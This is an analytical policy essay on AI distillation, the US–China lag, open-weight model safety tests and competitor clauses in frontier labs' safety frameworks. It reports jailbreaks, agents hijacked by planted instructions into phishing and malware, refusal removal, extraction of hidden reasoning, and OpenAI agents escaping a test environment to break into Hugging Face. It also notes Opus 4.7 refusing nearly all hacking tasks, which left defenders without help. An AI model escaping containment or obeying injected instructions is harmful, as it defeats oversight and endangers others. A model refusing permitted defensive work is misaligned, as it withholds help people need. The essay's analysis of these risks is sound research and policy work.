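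The institute used the distillation experiments as well as what was left over. But those experiments included tests on small models learning from much larger ones, and ChinaTalk itself calls the available evidence scarce. Other estimates are in a similar range, though they vary considerably. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. That isn't necessarily independent support, because Khan was writing for the Institute for Progress as recently as August 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks, so they also had a policy interest in the answer.

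### Doubts about the value of distillation

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and concluded that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

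The other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more. Lambert calculated that they obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good answers, so this was enough to make a meaningful difference. Lambert still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor, or think its effect could easily be measured in months. Copying a strong model sometimes makes the weaker one worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and finding out which outputs help is itself a research problem.

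Reinforcement learning also limits how much a company can copy. A model learns best from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A Chinese company can use Claude's answers to start training a model, but it must then do the part that takes the most computing itself. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason without such examples. It trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of reasoning, and the model worked, though it was less polished. A company that lost access to Claude could also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do.

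These are good reasons to think that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, but they support less strongly the idea that it would continue at the same speed, because human experts cost money and extra attempts use chips, and Chinese companies are short of both. Lambert was also writing before Anthropic made its larger accusations. At his 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times the amount he considered, though some of those tokens may be repetitive or useless.

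Lambert also argues that a copier can overtake the model it copies. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of its larger Opus model, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. A distilled model can therefore pass the larger model line it learned from, at least if the larger model's next version is late.

### What happened when access became harder

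If followers depend on distillation, they should fall further behind when they lose it. American companies began making distillation much harder in 2026. They had already stopped showing users the full reasoning that a model writes before answering, but attackers could still trick models into revealing it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards. Anthropic claims that its new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. It now charges for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, so the company seems serious about them.

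But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them.

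Hiding the reasoning helps least in agentic coding. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the developer can see the files it edits and the tests it runs, because much of this happens on the developer's own computer. A copier can run the code to check whether it works and train on the successful examples. Coding is also where Chinese companies appear to have copied most. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges focused on it, and Alibaba's targeted software engineering and long tasks. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or its results much worse.

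By November 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. The Institute for Progress estimate would predict a longer lag. Nobody can yet tell how much of the change comes from the defences against distillation, because the United States was also restricting chip rentals and American companies had just released stronger models. Zhipu AI reportedly postponed releases because it had too few chips.

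ByteDance gives a cleaner comparison because it gave up distillation voluntarily. Zhang acknowledged that this was causing the company to fall behind, which suggests that distillation had been helping. ByteDance can offer weaker models for a while because it earns money elsewhere. According to AI Under Heaven, The Information reported a different motive for the ban, which was to avoid angering the White House. Whatever the motive, if ByteDance learns to do without Claude, an American slowdown will affect it less than it affects a company that still copies Claude.

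### How long a slower leader would stay ahead

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and slows to half its normal speed. An independent follower continues at full speed and gains half a month every month, so it catches up in 14 months. By then the leader has made seven months of progress instead of 14, so it has delayed its most dangerous models by seven months, the length of its lead, as Amodei argues.

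If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower slows to three-quarters of its normal speed when the leader drops to half speed. It then gains only a quarter of a month on the leader every month and needs 28 months to catch up. By that point the leader has delayed its models by 14 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A starting lead of four months gives shorter times but the same pattern.

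| Lead | Share of follower's progress that comes from the leader | Time until the follower catches up | Delay the leader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | none | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | half | 28 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | none | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | half | 16 months | 8 months |

If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its normal speed, a follower with dependence d catches up after L/((1 − d)(1 − v)) months. The leader gains a delay of L/(1 − d) months, however much it slows down. Amodei's limit is the case where d is zero, and the water-skier is the case where d is one and the follower never catches up.

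The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without distillation and that distillation closes half of that gap, which fits a d of about one half. If distillation always closes half the gap, Chinese companies catch up only when they would have done so without it, which is after the leader has lost 13 months of progress. A leader working at half speed would take 26 months to lose that much.

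On the same assumptions, stopping distillation completely would not let American companies slow down for any longer. Chinese companies would drop to 13 months behind, but because they would no longer depend on American models, they would keep their full speed while American companies slowed, and would still catch up after 26 months. Blocking distillation could still be worthwhile, since it would make the models that Chinese companies publish in the meantime less capable. Chip controls are more useful for pacing because they slow the followers' own efforts.

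A slowdown may take time to affect the followers, because at first they would still have several months of American progress to copy. If a follower seven months behind kept its full speed for the first seven months and then slowed to three-quarters, it would catch up after 21 months instead of 28. A slowdown by one company would also achieve less than the table suggests, because a follower that could no longer learn much from Anthropic could turn to OpenAI.

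The outcome also depends on how the leader slows down. In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, companies face limits on what they put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. Each step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so giving up a large share of it delays progress less than one might expect. At 3.25 months per doubling, an American laboratory that permanently halved its computing power would lose about three months, provided that its computing power then grew at the usual rate. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

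Parrack is more optimistic and estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing as a rival at the same level can do research about 1.9 times as fast. An American laboratory with that advantage could give up about 70% of its research computing before slowing to its Chinese rival's pace. The American lead should have grown steadily if this estimate is right, but it has not. Copying could be the reason, which would support the case for dependence, but the benefits of extra computing might also be smaller than Parrack thinks.

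All these calculations assume steady speeds. Amodei believes that AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A follower that started this process while the leader was holding back could catch up much faster than the table shows. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories see a difficulty for companies that rely on copying, because those companies don't have the sophisticated infrastructure that the process may require.

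### Delaying release instead of development

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep developing at full speed but hold finished models longer for testing. This does not count as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. It also affects followers differently, because they can distil only models they can use.

Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind the newest public American model. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models puts it nine months behind the best model inside the American company. The American company then holds its models for six months longer before releasing them. The resulting gap depends on how much this delays the Chinese company.

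| Effect of the six-month hold on the follower | Lag behind the public model | Lag behind the internal model |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months' delay | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months' delay | 7 months | 15 months |

The American company's internal lead never shrinks, and it grows if the follower depends at all on public models. ChinaTalk considers something close to the last row plausible, because distillation and similar advantages are worth about six months to Chinese companies. But in the first two rows, customers see a Chinese model nearly as good as the best American one they can buy. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

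Delaying a model's release longer gives defenders more time to prepare, but it does less to prevent accidents inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a test environment, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. Unreleased weights can also be stolen, and the longer a company holds a model back, the further ahead of the best publicly available models a thief would be.

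## Safety tests of open-weight models

People can get around a frontier company's safeguards without breaking them by using an open-weight model that is capable enough to replace the frontier model and will do what it refuses to do. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind frontier models in hacking, so what they refuse to do matters a great deal.

### Refusal tests

In 2025 CAISI gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 a set of overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that the model responded to 94% of the requests, while American reference models responded to 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulation, these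 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

GLM-5.2 did better than R1 when CAISI tested it in July 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, so a developer behind the frontier does not have to get results as poor as R1's.

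But GLM-5.2 was much more compliant when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, each with up to 300 messages, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

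SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a worse result from the same model. It compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two American models in capability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's findings are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's hacking prompts also contained no stated malicious purpose. In that case, GLM-5.2's refusals would mainly stop people who reveal their malicious intent.

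Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not seem any stricter. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network.

Refusal figures also depend on who runs the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which filters requests, and on another company's servers without that filter. A refusal on Moonshot's service may come from the filter, which people who download the weights don't get. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. It tested the American models with their filters on, because that is how the public gets them.

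Closed models can be jailbroken too. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can at least patch them.

All these tests measure a model as its developer published it. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Refusal tests are good evidence about casual misuse and how much care a developer took, but poor evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

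### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what a determined attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

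The published model's refusals had hidden much of its ability. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, it scored about zero because it always refused. The altered model beat the human experts, who scored about 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with existing open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

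| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking challenges and simulated networks | Never better | Not compared |

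"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concludes that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, and OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model. The conclusion is better supported for biology than for hacking, where gpt-oss was compared only with o3. Because o3 is a closed model, its higher score doesn't show that attackers could already download something as good. But gpt-oss was weak at hacking in absolute terms. Neither it nor o3 got through any of five simulated networks without hints, and further training in hacking made little difference. Most of gpt-oss's failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

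OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so its study probably underestimated what attackers could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also testing a model it was preparing to release. Still, OpenAI did more than some other developers. Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

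The marginal risk of an open-weight model also depends on how well companies protect their closed models from misuse. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards become harder to bypass, attackers can get less from closed models, and the same open-weight release adds more risk.

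### When every step looks small

Comparing a new model with what people can already download is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can fail when every developer does it in turn. Suppose a test of a dangerous skill runs from 0 to 100, and experts think a model that scores 80 would be a serious danger in public hands. The best downloadable model scores 50, and developers agree to publish only models that score at most 5 points more than the best one already available.

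| Release | Score | Increase since the last release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 75 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 80 | 5 | 30 |

Every release passes, and the sixth reaches the danger level. The rule limits how much the score can rise with each release but not the number of releases, so the score can rise faster if more developers publish. Developers can also game the rule easily. A developer can't immediately publish a model that scores 65, but it can if it first publishes weaker versions that score 55 and 60.

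Measurement error makes small steps even harder to judge. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points, so a tester might not be able to tell a 5-point increase from no increase, although a 30-point increase would be obvious.

Open-weight models have improved similarly at hacking. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a whole simulated attack. The networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests a large change in under a year. The most recent gain looks much smaller. On a test of exploit building, UK AISI / CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2, which was a month older, at 24%.

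Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to a high or critical level without any single large jump.

One solution is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. If developers in the example may not publish a model that scores more than 15 points above the original 50, the fourth release fails. The objection is that a fixed baseline ignores what people can already download. Suppose an outsider publishes a model that scores 75. A developer following the rule still can't publish one that scores 70, although an attacker would have little reason to choose it over the outsider's. The rule would then mostly hurt legitimate users, who might prefer the weaker model because it is cheaper or comes from a company they trust.

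Gomes (2026) takes this objection further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that capable weights are already in circulation and that no country can contain them alone. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to move to foreign providers and informal channels that nobody audits. Much of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use chatbots their employers have banned. It's good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show how many attackers would find a substitute if a particular model stayed closed.

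The right baseline depends on what other developers would do without the release. In the table, the rule allows the second release only because of the first. Without the first, a model scoring 60 would be 10 points above the best available one, and the rule would block it. If developers follow the rule, the first release therefore adds more than its own 5 points of risk. But if the next developer doesn't follow the rule and would publish a model scoring 60 anyway, the first release adds 5 points of risk for a few months and very little after that.

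Developers could report both the increase in danger since the last release and the increase since a fixed date. They could use the first figure to help decide whether one more release would matter, and hospitals and software companies could use the second to see how much more danger they need to prepare for.

### Safeguards that might survive a download

Refusal training is one of the safeguards that remain after release, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but users can undo it. A more durable safeguard would have to limit what the model can do.

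Developers can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model reveals less once its refusals are removed. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out harmful biology content and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini.

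This suggests that mild filtering achieves little. It is weaker evidence about thorough filtering, because half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, argues more optimistically that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Even thorough filtering might not be enough for a model that can search the web, since it could look up some of what its developer left out. Web browsing was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered model improved at biology.

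Filtering is probably less useful against hacking. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back were general, so a model that gets better at long tasks that use software tools is likely to get better at hacking too. A developer also can't remove everything a hacker needs to know without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Modular training, a newer approach, broadly aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove before publishing the weights. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. If it works, a company could train one model, keep the full version for customers it has checked, and publish the rest. An attacker might still be able to teach the published version what it lacks. Researchers could test how hard that is by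 repeating OpenAI's exercise, giving skilled people a large budget to try to restore the missing abilities.

Other safeguards work outside the model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that runs a public chatbot on an open-weight model could use Shieldstral to block dangerous requests, but an attacker running a private copy of the chatbot's model would leave Shieldstral out. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips, which could verify what is running on them and limit unapproved computing. These safeguards would be harder to avoid, but he acknowledges that older chips lack them and that they could threaten civil liberties.

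### Whether open models help defenders

Opus 4.7 refused nearly everything in SaferAI's hacking test. Such refusals make a model look good in a safety test, but they can also make it useless to defenders. Hugging Face had this problem with Claude after the July 2026 break-in and used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. It was well behind in CAISI's test of building exploits, scoring 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the frontier in the skills that defenders need most than in those that attackers need most. This conclusion is tentative because different organisations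 ran the tests and attackers also need to find flaws.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A single incident at a technology company with its own AI experts doesn't show which of them is right, since a hospital would find it much harder to set up an open-weight model during an attack.

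Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A few days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that people may be overestimating the threat, given Kimi K3's failures in the Chrome tests. But Kimi K3 is an older model, so its failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

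In Epoch AI's later tests, GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox security fixes. These attacks give more support to Papadatos. Firefox's developers had already found the flaws and written the fixes, so they needed more time to get the fixes onto people's computers, not a better model for finding flaws.

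## What safety frameworks and pledges say about competitors

A frontier company that sees dangerous open-weight models spreading may decide that its own safeguards no longer prevent much harm, and relax them. Several companies have reserved the right to do this in their safety frameworks. The wording of these competitor clauses determines whether a developer half a year behind the frontier could trigger them, or only a close rival.

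### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If the models outgrew the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

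The first version of the pledge, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

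Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic now promises to hold back only in certain competitive situations, whereas it previously had to hold back unless a reckless rival gave it a reason not to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes a collective action problem. If one company pauses development to work on safety while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

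The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of request and share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, because a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make even a well-funded group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of RAND's five levels of security. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

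In this policy, Anthropic gives outsiders to an industry-wide safety regime as its reason for not promising to meet the recommendations alone. But outsiders also make the recommendations stricter, because the right level of security depends on the strongest outsider likely to try to steal the weights. If a powerful state stays outside the regime, the weights need more protection.

### When Anthropic must still delay

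The appendix on competitors applies to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they cross its threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

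What Anthropic owes once it has such a model, or is about to, depends on its rivals:

| Rivals that have or will soon have a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Some, and strong evidence shows that all of them have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
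| Some, and at least one has not contained the risk | No promise to delay |
| Unclear | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic judges that one of the first two rows applies |

One careless rival is enough to put Anthropic in the third row, which is the situation people have in mind when they worry about a race. Anthropic may still choose to pause there. It made this explicit in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that version 3.0 was unclear, and it now promises to "strongly consider" pausing even when the appendix doesn't require it.

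Under this clause, a rival's release frees Anthropic from the promise in the first row only if the rival has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. An open-weight model that is good at hacking but can't automate research would not free Anthropic from that promise. Version 3.4 does not contain the broader rule reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

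It is harder to say whether Moonshot counts as a rival, because Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "significant lead". In the summer of 2026, estimates were that Moonshot would need close to nine months to reach the American frontier. Moonshot is too far behind to count if "soon" means within six months, but if it means within a year, Moonshot alone could release Anthropic from its promise.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead will probably not apply as long as it and OpenAI stay as close as they are now, regardless of Chinese models. Both companies produced models with unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that OpenAI was far from building whatever Anthropic was about to build.

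Anthropic's promise requires it to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty also favours continuing. Rivals hide their unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams are most careful when they know nothing about each other's capabilities.

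In the other direction, the appendix also commits Anthropic to making a serious effort to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This fits what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can tighten safeguards as well as loosen them, at least where the safeguards are inexpensive.

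### The threshold in November 2026

These commitments became less hypothetical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus, amended on 10 November, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

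METR, an outside evaluator, finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold months before, with its models of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated from unpublished figures that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 required. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

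It's uncertain whether the determination activates the promise to delay. The promise covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which could describe the future models in the prospectus. But the prospectus doesn't identify those models or give an expected date for them, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Later that month, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and postponed a training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the postponement as proactive and not a response to a particular risk, so the postponement doesn't show that Anthropic was applying the appendix.

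Anthropic has also changed the threshold while approaching it, rewriting the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July definition, a constant or slowing rate of progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. There is a case for this, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. However, the same company defines the threshold, measures its distance from it, and faces the consequences of crossing it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models.

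### Who decides, and what the public learns

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company goes ahead with a model. They explain their reasoning in a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission.

If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the risk report. When the risk across the industry is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

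Under this procedure, developers far behind Anthropic can influence it, which they largely cannot do under the appendix. In a marginal-risk argument, Anthropic can cite any AI system that adds to the danger, including an open-weight model that is far from automating research. For example, if people can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, Anthropic can cite that model to justify releasing its own.

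Readers of the public report may not be able to check such an argument, because Anthropic can remove trade secrets and other sensitive details. It must mark each redaction and try to justify it briefly. An independent review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outsider could not properly judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing criticism that contains no confidential information.

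Anthropic can also change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company doesn't need permission from anyone outside. It must publish the new text and a record of the changes no later than the day the revision takes effect, so it can't remove a commitment without disclosing it.

### Other companies' clauses

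OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company in its April 2025 version to lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

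OpenAI's duty to announce the change is clearer than anything in Anthropic's appendix, but a developer behind the frontier could more easily trigger OpenAI's clause, because High is a fixed level of capability rather than a distance from the frontier. Suppose OpenAI's best model reaches High in January and another company's open-weight model reaches it in July. OpenAI could then argue for weaker safeguards on its models at that level, even though the frontier has moved on. Its promise to remain more protective than the other developer would hardly limit it, because almost any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove. The requirement not to increase overall risk is a much better protection, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

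Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some measures to the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do. This reasoning is strongest for the security of model weights, since a thief who can't steal one company's model can try another's.

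Meta's framework of February 2025 needs no separate exception, because its definition of danger already includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches the critical level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. A model therefore doesn't reach that level if another available model would do just as well. Özcan and colleagues found that the framework contains no commitment to publish assessments, so outsiders might never learn that Meta had made this comparison.

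xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on fixed numbers. For example, it required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a test. A number like that doesn't move when a rival publishes something dangerous, though it is only as good as the test, and xAI can change it.

| Framework | What can justify weaker safeguards or no delay | Must the company disclose it? | Could a distant open-weight follower be the cause? |
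|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's appendix, July 2026 | A careless rival that has or will soon have a highly capable model | Partly, in risk reports | Only if "soon" covers the length of its lag |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure, July 2026 | Risks that other AI systems pose anyway | Yes, but it can redact details | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Yes | Yes, once it reaches that level |
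| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar measures | Not specified | Possibly |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model that enables the same catastrophe | No | Yes |

In every case, the company that benefits from the exception decides whether it applies. Under several of these clauses, the case for safeguards at a fixed level of danger can weaken once open-weight developers' models reach that level, even if the leading company is far ahead by then.

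### Which companies have promised anything

Competitor clauses would matter less if competitors had made similar promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set limits on the risk they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

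The signatories included three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), two from the UAE (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and France's Mistral. In 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a safety framework, including G42 and Naver but none of the other six companies named here. Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating user inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 without a published safety framework.

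The followers that matter most to the leaders' argument have a poor record. G42 buys American chips and doesn't threaten to overtake anyone, but Zhipu makes some of the strongest open-weight models in the world. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed.

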